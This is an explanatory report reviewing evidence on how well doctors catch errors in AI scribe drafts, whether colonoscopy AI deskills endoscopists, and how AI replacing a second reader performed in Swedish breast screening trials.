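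Doctors' own notes also contain mistakes, so an error rate for AI drafts alone doesn't show that scribes make records worse. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe company's study that found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes for the same visits. The company was testing its own product, and the 20% may partly reflect a strict definition of invention. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* reports that doctors approved 92% of AI-generated discharge summaries and 70% of those written by clinicians. The AI summaries may have been more accurate, or they may only have read better.

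### What doctors catch

The audit by Fox and colleagues did not test whether doctors would have corrected the errors before signing. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in a paediatric emergency department that did. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge documents drafted by a language model or assembled from a standard template. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts. Although these were discharge documents rather than consultation notes, the doctors had the same job of editing and signing an AI draft.

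| Type of error | In the drafts | Corrected by doctors | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported additions | 22 | 18 | 82% |
| Wrong expansions of abbreviations | 22 | 6 | 27% |
| Both | 44 | 24 | 55% |

The numbers are small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Treating each error as independent gives 95% confidence intervals of about 61% to 93% for additions and 13% to 48% for abbreviations. A wrong expansion is probably harder to notice because it looks normal. If a draft turns "MS" into "multiple sclerosis" when the doctor meant "mitral stenosis", the reader still sees the name of a disease where they expect one. An unsupported addition probably stands out more because the doctor doesn't remember making that claim.

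Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts (83%) but left 16 of the 22 wrong expansions in place. A hospital that counted only edited drafts would have missed this and concluded that the doctors were reviewing carefully. The consequences seem to have been limited, since the researchers rated no discrepancy in the 117 final medical records as seriously consequential.

More encouragingly, O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition alone often produces phrases that make no sense, which readers notice. A language model may turn the same misheard words into a fluent sentence, so reviewers may miss more errors in an AI scribe's notes.

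Doctors' edits can also make an AI draft slightly worse. In a South Korean study, six emergency doctors edited AI drafts of discharge notes. The edited notes scored 4.23 out of 5 for completeness, compared with 4.34 for the unedited drafts and 4.03 for notes that doctors wrote by hand, according to JUCM, an urgent care journal.

The Davis pilot gives a rough idea of what these detection rates could mean in a clinic. Its doctors used the scribe for 7,545 notes. If 5.3% of all the drafts contained a potentially serious error, there were about 400 such drafts. Doctors who caught 82% of those errors would have signed about 70 notes with the error still in them, and doctors who caught 27% would have signed about 290. Both detection rates come from documents and doctors outside the pilot. Doctors could catch a higher share of serious errors, because a dangerous mistake stands out more, or a lower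 share, because such errors appear in only about one note in 19 and people miss more of what they rarely see.

### Whether doctors check less as they get used to a scribe

Aslim and colleagues followed 1,868 doctors in a US hospital network that introduced Abridge in stages between 2024 and 2025. Doctors generally left 80% to 90% of the AI's text unchanged. The share they left unchanged was 4.0 percentage points higher after two to five months than in their first month, and 10.8 points higher after six to twelve months.

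This rise may be overstated. Elsewhere in the paper, Aslim and colleagues report that acceptance jumped to 80–85% as soon as doctors got the scribe and then stayed broadly stable. For primary care doctors, they estimate a rise of 30.5 points after six to twelve months, which would take the share above 100% if it started at 80%. The analysis behind that estimate has the same number of observations as another that includes the months before doctors had the scribe, which count as zero acceptance. If it also includes those months, part of the rise comes from doctors starting to use the scribe. It is safer to conclude that doctors accepted most of the text from the start and showed no sign of becoming more critical.

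To explain whatever part of the rise is real, Aslim and colleagues favour the idea that doctors learn to use the scribe well. Recordings grew by about three minutes per note over the year, so doctors may be giving the scribe more to work with. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) supports this with interviews of 30 clinicians who used Abridge at another hospital system. Many had changed how they talk to patients. When a patient points to a rash, for example, the clinician says aloud that it is on the right arm. Some go over the whole plan at the end of the visit so that the scribe records it clearly. Drafts made from fuller recordings should need fewer corrections.

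A more worrying explanation is that doctors stopped reading the drafts as closely. They had received months of mostly good drafts and were seeing five or six more patients a month than before, both of which would encourage automation complacency. Aslim and colleagues add that the mix of doctors or visits may have changed. They also treat the notes' ratings as a sign that doctors were satisfied, but they measured how often doctors rated a note, not how highly.

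Counting edits can't show whether the drafts have improved or the doctor is catching a smaller share of the errors. Suppose a doctor corrects eight errors per 100 notes in the first month and four per 100 a year later. If the drafts improved from ten errors per 100 notes to five, the doctor still catches 80% and now misses one error instead of two. If the drafts still contain ten errors, the doctor catches only 40% and misses six.

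Many edits do not correct errors. Among the clinicians Guo and colleagues interviewed, 26 mentioned editing to make the note more professional or easier to read, 25 to meet billing, legal or evidence requirements, and 17 to keep the record accurate. One changes "black stool" to "melena", the medical term. Another writes "low suspicion for lupus" instead of ruling it out, as legal protection. A doctor who stops polishing the prose will make far fewer edits but may catch just as many mistakes.

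The same problem affects the most striking figure from the Davis pilot, where doctors signed 143 of 960 notes (14.9%) without changing a word. This need not mean they were careless, because about two-thirds of the drafts that doctors rated had no problems, and they could have left many more untouched without missing anything. Taylor and colleagues do not report how many of the 143 notes contained errors, so the figure doesn't show whether doctors missed any. Individual doctors changed between 1.9% and 69.3% of the words on average, a range so wide that it probably reflects habits and specialties more than the quality of the drafts.

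Editing time might seem a better measure. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) compared notes that the same clinicians wrote with and without an AI scribe across 14 US emergency departments. Clinicians spent about as long editing the AI's notes as their own, with a median difference of 0.17 minutes (95% confidence interval −1.00 to +1.55). This might suggest that they weren't rushing through the AI's drafts.

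But the clock started only when the clinician first typed or placed the cursor in the draft, and it stopped after a minute without activity, so it would miss a clinician who read the whole draft carefully before touching it. The researchers also excluded notes with text but no editing time as implausible, which may have removed notes that clinicians signed without any review. Clinicians also chose when to use the scribe, and used it for only 8.6% of notes, so they may have picked visits that suited it.

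### What a minute of reading costs

Scribes save less time than their popularity might suggest. The largest comparison, published in JAMA in 2026, covers more than 1,800 clinicians with scribes and 6,770 without them at five US institutions. Clinicians with scribes spent 16 minutes less a day on documentation, a fall of 10%, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*. That figure already includes the time they spend checking notes, so a doctor who sees 16 patients a day would lose the whole saving by spending one more minute reading each note.

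This calculation slightly understates the time saved per draft because it assumes that the AI drafted all 16 notes. Only 32% of users used the scribe in more than half of their visits. A doctor who saved 16 minutes by using it for eight patients could spend two extra minutes on each draft before using up the savings. Frequent users also saved three times as much documentation time. If that means three times the average, they saved 48 minutes a day, or three minutes for each of 16 notes.

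Careful editing may take more time than that. O'Kane and colleagues cite simulations in which clinicians took a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, or 72 minutes for 16 notes. Doctors in a busy clinic probably spend less, but nobody knows how much of the difference comes from editing efficiently and how much from skipping the reading.

Trials show mixed results on whether AI scribes save time. In a randomised trial of two scribes, O'Kane and colleagues found that only one saved time compared with usual care. Xi (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* that both also continued to produce clinically significant inaccuracies. AI drafting may be better suited to short, structured documents. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues found that the South Korean doctors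 took a median of 32 seconds to finish an AI-drafted discharge note and 69.5 seconds to write one themselves. But a small trial in Kyoto, *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, found no clear time saving for discharge summaries. Reviewing an AI draft was 59 seconds faster than writing from scratch, but the confidence interval ranged from 151 seconds faster to 32 seconds slower.

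Hospitals could accept slower reviewing if they valued scribes for reasons other than saving time. The JAMA study's senior author thinks the time saved is too small to explain why doctors with scribes report less burnout. In the emergency departments, 82.0% of surveyed patients gave the top rating for listening when the clinician used a scribe, compared with 76.6% otherwise. A hospital that cares most about these benefits could tell doctors to use the 16 minutes saved to read the notes. The network that Aslim and colleagues studied seems to have used the time differently, since doctors' billed work rose by about 20%.

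Doctors who have only a minute to check a note should spend it on the riskiest parts. Fox and colleagues recommend checking allergies and medicines, any examination the note describes, the patient's identity if the record doesn't supply it, the diagnosis the doctor gave the patient, and plans that the note may present as completed. The list should also help doctors notice omissions, because they can see from it what the note ought to contain. No one has yet shown that doctors who use the list catch more errors.

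### Comparing drafts with signed notes

Yesil argues that hospitals should compare the AI's unedited drafts with the final records to find errors that persist. This comparison alone shows only what doctors changed, so it has the same weakness as counting edits. It becomes much more useful if someone also checks the draft against the recording, because the hospital can then see which of the draft's errors remain in the signed note and calculate separate detection rates for doses, abbreviations and omissions.

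The audit could be fairly small. If 31% of drafts contain an error, a sample of 115 notes would include about 36 with errors. If each of those had one error, a measured detection rate of 80% would have a margin of about 13 points either way, and a rate of 40% a margin of about 16. A hospital that repeated the audit a year later would probably notice if detection had halved, but not if it had fallen from 80% to 70%. Measuring detection for individual types of error would take a larger sample.

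Cost is not the main obstacle if AI does the searching. Fox and colleagues spent about $530 on AI models to audit 565 notes, or less than a dollar each. The hospital would have to keep the same models and instructions from one audit to the next, because a change in either could be mistaken for a change in the doctors. It would also need patient-data agreements with any outside AI companies it sent transcripts to. And it would have to work quickly, since the network Aslim and colleagues studied keeps recordings and transcripts for only 30 days.

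To run these audits, a hospital also needs access to the drafts. In the Davis pilot, because of technical problems, the scribe company could supply editing data on individual notes for only 960 of 7,545 cases. A hospital should probably require access to drafts in its contract with the scribe company.

Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking how many notes doctors leave unedited or edit heavily, as an easier routine measure. This can't give a detection rate, for the reasons above. But a sudden rise in unedited notes would be a good reason to audit a sample, whether the scribe had improved or the doctors were more tired.

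### Using AI to check the notes

A second AI model could read every transcript and flag problems before the doctor signs. Some scribes already include a similar check. Abridge's looks for claims the transcript doesn't support and corrects or removes them. In the company's own tests, it detected 97% of invented content. If it works as well in practice, doctors will see only the inventions it misses.

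These systems are much worse at detecting omissions. Fox and colleagues tested AI judges in a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, ordinary judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 at telling clean notes from notes with added or altered content, but between 0.50 and 0.63 when the flawed notes had something missing.

This is a problem because omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors in the earlier audits that Fox and colleagues reviewed. The share was only 23% in their own audit, but they attribute this largely to their strict panel, which confirmed few possible omissions.

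AI judges could still help doctors catch wrongly expanded abbreviations. These are a form of altered content, which judges are fairly good at finding and the emergency doctors mostly missed. The judge would need the original shorthand and enough context to know what it meant. Nobody has tested this combination on the emergency department's drafts.

Fox and colleagues detected omissions better by having the AI list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. One version does this in separate steps and names the missing fact. The other uses a single automatically refined prompt, which catches more omissions but gives only a score. The table shows how both versions would perform on 1,000 notes if 15.4% had an omission, the share in the main audit.

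| | Notes with an omission, flagged | Notes with an omission, not flagged | Other notes flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate steps | 38 | 116 | 23 |
| Single prompt | 57 | 97 | 52 |

The researchers measured these detection rates on test notes from which they had removed a known fact. The single prompt did better on omissions graded critical, catching 58.9% of them. Neither version catches an omission if the missing fact also appears elsewhere in the note. Fox and colleagues warn that a hospital would have to reset the flagging threshold using its own notes.

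Doctors may also read less carefully once they know an AI has checked the note. With the single prompt, 891 of the 1,000 notes would have no flag, and 97 of those would still be missing something. A note without a flag would have an 11% chance of an omission, down from 15% before the check, so a doctor who skimmed the unflagged notes could easily miss more omissions than the AI had found.

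## Colonoscopy in Poland before and after AI

Doctors who have been skimming an AI scribe's drafts can go back to reading them carefully, because they still know how to write a note. Deskilling would be harder to reverse. The best-known evidence that AI deskills doctors comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland.

### What the software does and what the centres measured

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly withdrawing the camera. The doctor is looking for polyps, especially adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Polyp-detecting software analyses the live video and marks anything on the screen that resembles a polyp. The doctor has to judge whether each marked spot is a polyp, and also has to search the bowel as if the software weren't there, to find any polyps it hasn't marked.

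The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. A colonoscopy in which the doctor finds one of four adenomas counts the same as one in which the doctor finds all four. The rate can't measure the share of adenomas found because nobody knows how many there were. Still, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reports that patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to die of colorectal cancer after a colonoscopy.

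The Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021 as part of a trial. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so doctors couldn't choose when to use it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations without AI in roughly the three months before the software arrived with those in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the software arrived. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

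Before AI was introduced, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). After it was introduced, they found one in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without it (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (0.53 to 0.89), which would take a rate of 28.4% down to about 21.5%, with a plausible range of 17% to 26%.

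There was no sign that doctors were missing the most dangerous growths. They found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and they found cancer in six patients before and eight after. But these findings are rare, and the confidence interval for advanced adenomas includes a fall of about half.

### Other explanations for the fall

Nobody randomly assigned doctors to start using AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which should lower the rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for recorded differences moved the odds ratio only from 0.70 to 0.69, so age and sex don't explain the fall.

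Unrecorded differences between patients might explain the fall in adenoma detection. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients. Poland also suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. Those people may have been less likely to have adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture.

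Doctors may have hurried in the later period, when the centres did 1,382 eligible colonoscopies, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. However, because of the same suspension, these examinations partly took the place of screening ones, so the doctors may have been no busier overall. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which would help show whether they hurried.

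Six months is too short for much gradual change in doctors this experienced. But without comparison centres that never got the software, the researchers can't rule out some other event that winter. One reason to suspect one is that doctors using AI found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, less than they had found without it a few months earlier, although the difference could be due to chance. In earlier randomised trials, AI raised the rate by about 8 points, so one might have expected about 36%. Deskilling could explain the shortfall if doctors also searched less carefully when the software was on. A change in the patients or working conditions would also explain it.

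Another weakness is that the study had only 19 doctors. Most had lower rates after AI, and only four had higher ones, but the size of the fall depends heavily on a few people. The five women's rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. If the women's rate had not changed, the overall fall would have been about 2 points. There is no obvious reason why a doctor's sex would matter here. The centres also differed a lot.

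| Centre | Before AI | After, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) |
| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) |
| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) |
| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) |

Luck explains the differences between centres better than it explains the overall fall. Centres 1 and 3 started highest and fell furthest, as would happen if their autumn had been unusually good. By the same reasoning, centres 2 and 4, which started lower, should have risen, but they fell slightly.

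If AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may mislead, because doctors seem unlikely to have lost decades of skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without AI. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI, and another in which readers of mammograms found fewer cancers when they expected AI support. A doctor who has got used to waiting for the AI to mark polyps could probably recover faster than one who has forgotten what a flat polyp looks like.

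The Polish researchers have become more cautious. Budzyń and Romańczyk first said the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior", according to The Hospitalist. In a December 2025 reply to letters about the study, they and co-author Yuichi Mori called the work hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to test whether the effect is genuine.

### Later studies of unaided performance

Mori also worked on a Norwegian trial that found no deskilling, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI, with AI and after its removal. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma.

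| | Before AI | With AI | After removal | Adjusted or modelled odds ratio, after vs before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

For experienced doctors, the interval excludes a loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but a smaller loss is still possible. The two studies also measured different situations, since the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may wear off after doctors stop using the software. The experienced Norwegians may also never have come to depend on it, since it didn't help them find more polyps.

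*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, a Japanese study by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), comes closer to the Polish situation. It analysed 4,712 colonoscopies at a centre that had the software in half its rooms for three years. Unaided performance didn't decline. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI kept improving, and the others showed no significant change. This is fairly good evidence against a large, lasting loss, although three years of ordinary learning could hide a small one. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the result reassuring but noted that the team included developers of the software.

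*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a later letter about the same data, reports that doctors without AI found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. It suggests that AI may distract doctors with tiny polyps. Since invasive cancers are usually hard to overlook, a hidden difference between the patients seems at least as likely. Either way, a stable adenoma detection rate doesn't guarantee that doctors are still finding the growths that matter most.

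Budzyń and colleagues also argued that deskilling could have made AI look better than it is in earlier trials. If using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, comparing their results with and without it exaggerates the benefit. The study by Dominitz and colleagues largely avoids this problem because it compared 42 randomly selected US veterans' facilities that received the software with 97 that didn't. Calafiore (2026) reports in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* that the adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at facilities with the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. Any deskilling there was too small to cancel the benefit of having AI available. The study didn't measure how well the doctors who had the software would have done if they had lost it.

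Evidence from other specialties is thin. In *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), Sánchez appraised nine main studies of AI and doctors' diagnostic performance, and only the Polish study measured unaided skill after a period of using AI. He chose the studies by judgement, so there may be others. The closest evidence on the effects of many years of automation concerns accountants. In *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026), Lenharo describes research by Tapani Rinta-Kahila's team on accountants who lost their automated software after using it for more than a decade. They had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

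### What a loss of skill would do to checking

Suppose 100 patients each have one adenoma. The software marks 90, and the doctor would find 75% of the other ten without help, missing two or three. If the doctor's unaided skill falls by a fifth, to 60%, they miss four. Now suppose a faulty update makes the software mark only 50. The doctor with full skill misses 12 or 13, and the deskilled doctor misses 20. The loss of skill adds one or two missed adenomas while the software works well and seven or eight when it doesn't, so a hospital would see little harm from it until the software failed.

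Even the deskilled doctor in this example would find 30 polyps that the software hadn't marked, and might well realise that something was wrong. A loss of skill as large as the Polish one would weaken checking without ending it, but a doctor who could find almost nothing alone would not have this warning.

Some lost skills stop mattering. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Tanner (2026) reports that the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalled worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he said, they no longer needed to, because the newer techniques could handle many of those complications. Doctors' skill at detecting polyps could also become unnecessary if hospitals had another reliable way to catch the software's failures. As long as hospitals rely on doctors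 to catch them, doctors need to keep that skill.

### Trainees who never learn the skill

When experienced doctors lose a skill, a hospital can compare their results with their earlier ones, and they may recover the skill with practice. Trainees who use AI from the start may never learn it. A before-and-after study like the Polish one can't detect this, because these trainees have no earlier results from working without AI. Their results may look good as long as the software is running. An editorial on the veterans' study, which Calafiore quotes, warned that AI could act as a crutch that hides trainees' weaknesses until someone removes it.

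In a letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov explain how this might happen. Doctors who wait for the software's cues may stop searching the bowel systematically, and trainees may never develop the search habits of the best endoscopists. The software also doesn't warn doctors when they have left part of the lining out of view or withdrawn the camera too quickly.

There is some evidence against this fear. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) concluded that training with AI improved trainees' later colonoscopies. But the study included only six endoscopists, so differences in individual talent could easily have produced the result. The less experienced Norwegians did no worse after AI than before, but three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. All seven had also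 done at least 100 before the trial, so their results are weak evidence about someone who has used AI since their first week.

Lenharo reports a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic that tested learning more directly, in software engineering. The trial had 52 engineers do a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group scored 50% on average and the others 67%. They did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, which is the skill a reviewer needs. One short task can't show what years of training with AI would do, and finding polyps is a visual skill that doctors may learn differently.

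### Regular practice without AI

The usual proposal is for doctors to work without AI from time to time. In a letter about the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduled periods of routine work or simulation with the software off. They interpret what happened in Poland as "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors put less effort into spotting polyps and more into other parts of the examination. They think this is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong.

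After the software arrived, the Polish doctors still did 648 of their 1,382 colonoscopies, or 47%, without it. If AI caused the fall, that much unaided practice wasn't enough to prevent it. The Japanese doctors also worked at a centre where half the rooms had no software, and their performance didn't decline. Unaided practice may have protected their skills, or using the software may not have been eroding them.

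None of these studies tested practice without AI as a remedy. A test would randomly assign doctors who use AI to different amounts of unaided work, then measure how well they all perform without AI. Mori told Lenharo in June 2026 that there was "no established solution against deskilling". Practice might work better than the Polish experience suggests if doctors also got feedback, because a doctor who misses a polyp during routine work without AI usually doesn't find out.

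Doctors may miss more adenomas when they practice without AI. At the veterans' facilities, having AI available raised the adenoma detection rate by about 5 percentage points relative to the other facilities. If a doctor did 50 colonoscopies a year without AI, there might be two or three patients in whom the doctor found no adenoma but would have found one with AI. The difference could be smaller elsewhere, since many observational studies have found no benefit from AI. Simulation with recorded videos would avoid this risk to patients. It would also show what share of known polyps a doctor finds, although doctors may concentrate harder in a test, and watching a video doesn't test how well they handle the camera.

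For trainees, occasional days without AI may come too late or be too few. A more cautious approach would be to withhold the software until they reach a set standard without it, but this would delay a benefit. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, Altal, Jadallah and colleagues (2026) concluded from randomised trials that AI helps less experienced doctors find more adenomas while they are using it. An experienced supervisor watching the same screen could make up for some of the lost benefit.

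Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. This is sensible because a combined figure can hide a fall in unaided skill, but it would rarely work for individual doctors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each period. The Polish doctors averaged 76 each across both periods combined. A department of ten doctors could reach the required number if each did 82 unaided examinations per period, but it would then know only that the group had declined, not which doctors needed help.

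## Breast screening where AI replaces a second reader

In breast screening, hospitals have begun using AI to replace one of the two people who check each result, whereas polyp-detecting software only assists the doctor. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts. According to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, several countries find this hard to sustain because they are short of experienced breast radiologists. In Sweden, if either reader flags something, two radiologists discuss the images and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. This process finds cancer in only about five women in 1,000, so nearly all second readings confirm that nothing is wrong. Hospitals could save time by dropping some of these readings if someone can show which ones are safe to drop.

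### The Swedish trial

The best evidence comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a trial at four sites in south-west Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, Kristina Lång of Lund University and her colleagues randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

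*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported what the radiologists found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) added the cancers that screening had missed and doctors diagnosed over the next two years.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
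|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers diagnosed later (interval cancers) | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with almost the same number of false alarms. They probably saved less than 44% of their reading time, because the mammograms that no longer got a second reading were the most normal-looking ones, which tend to be quick to read.

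The AI group went without most second readings, and its radiologists could see the software's marks on the images, so the trial can't separate the effects of these two changes. Keeping both radiologists and adding AI might find even more cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier Swedish study in which two radiologists plus AI as an independent third reader did better than conventional reading. That approach still requires two radiologists, so it doesn't help a hospital that can't find enough of them.

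### Cancers found between screening rounds

If a radiologist overlooks a cancer, that day's screening figures don't show it. The woman is told that all is well, and the mistake may come to light only when she finds a lump. A cancer diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round is called an interval cancer. Some are too small to see at screening, but ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) cites estimates that radiologists could have spotted 20–30% of interval cancers. Interval cancers also tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. Dropping second readings could do harm even if screening finds more cancers, because the extra ones could be slow-growing while radiologists miss more of the dangerous ones. Tracking interval cancers would show whether this was happening.

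The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to count AI-supported reading as no worse if they could rule out a rise of more than 20%, and it narrowly met that standard. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, and an 18% rise would mean about one extra for every 3,000 women screened. This is decent evidence that dropping the second readings while adding AI support did no serious harm.

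The evidence that AI prevented interval cancers is weaker. The AI group had fewer of the aggressive subtypes, 43 compared with 59, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in nine. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, notes that the overall 12% reduction in interval cancers was not statistically significant either.

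If the 76 extra cancers found at screening in the AI group had all been about to cause symptoms within two years, that group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers, but it had only 11 fewer. So most of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced later, perhaps at the next screening, or never have troubled the woman. Their types are fairly reassuring, since 53 were invasive and about half of the others were high-grade. We should learn more from the next screening round, because cancers found early in one round should be missing from the next.

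### Software that spread before the evidence

American hospitals adopted an earlier kind of mammography software without waiting for evidence like MASAI's. The FDA approved computer-aided detection, which marks suspicious spots on the image, in 1998. By 2001 radiologists were using it for less than 5% of screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, increased its payments for using the software, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of screening mammograms among Medicare patients. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) give these figures in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* and put the cost at over $400 million a year.

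*Influence of computer-aided detection on performance of screening mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007), the first large study of routine use, analysed 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities, seven of which had introduced computer-aided detection software. At those seven, false alarms rose from 98 to 128 per 1,000 women without cancer, and biopsies rose by a fifth. Cancer detection barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. Use of the software still grew, and five years later radiologists were using it with digital images for 83% of screening mammograms in the US registries that Lehman's team studied.

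Lehman and colleagues then examined 625,625 digital mammograms and found the same cancer detection rate, 4.1 per 1,000, with and without the software. The 107 radiologists who worked both ways caught 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues urge caution about that comparison because it covers only a subgroup, but they offer a plausible explanation. Even on optimistic assumptions, the software made 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for every extra cancer it revealed, so radiologists had to dismiss nearly all of its marks. An earlier experiment also found that radiologists were more likely to pass over a visible lesion if the software hadn't marked it. In a commentary on the results, Fenton called for Medicare to stop paying for the software, according to The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*.

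The older software had done well in a randomised trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008). Among 31,057 women in England, one reader with the software found 198 of 227 cancers and two readers without it found 199. The recall rate was slightly higher with the software, at 3.9% compared with 3.4%. It is unclear why the software let one reader match two in England but added nothing in American practice. The English readers may have specialised more in screening, or tried harder because they were in a trial. Either explanation would be a reason to keep measuring results after hospitals adopt MASAI's method.

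Radiologists have better reason to pay attention to modern software. In Norwegian data on the version of Transpara used in MASAI, radiologists found cancer at screening in about one in 19 mammograms that scored 10.

### Radiologists given wrong scores

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with help from what they were told was AI. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The suggestions were right for the ten practice cases and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

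| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists made mistakes more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Comparing radiologists' accuracy after wrong suggestions with their accuracy after correct ones, rather than with no suggestion, overstates the harm. A wrong category also doesn't always mean a missed cancer. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggested categories that were too high, which would lead to needless recalls. Users would also soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong about 30% of mammograms.

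*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) describes a later test that used a real product. Three radiologists double-read 758 old mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, then read them again with AI six weeks later. With AI, they missed 39 cancers they had caught the first time and caught 16 they had previously missed, so sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%. False alarms also fell, from 33% of healthy women to 14%. The AI had been set to flag about as many healthy women as an ordinary screening radiologist would, and the readers moved towards its higher threshold for flagging.

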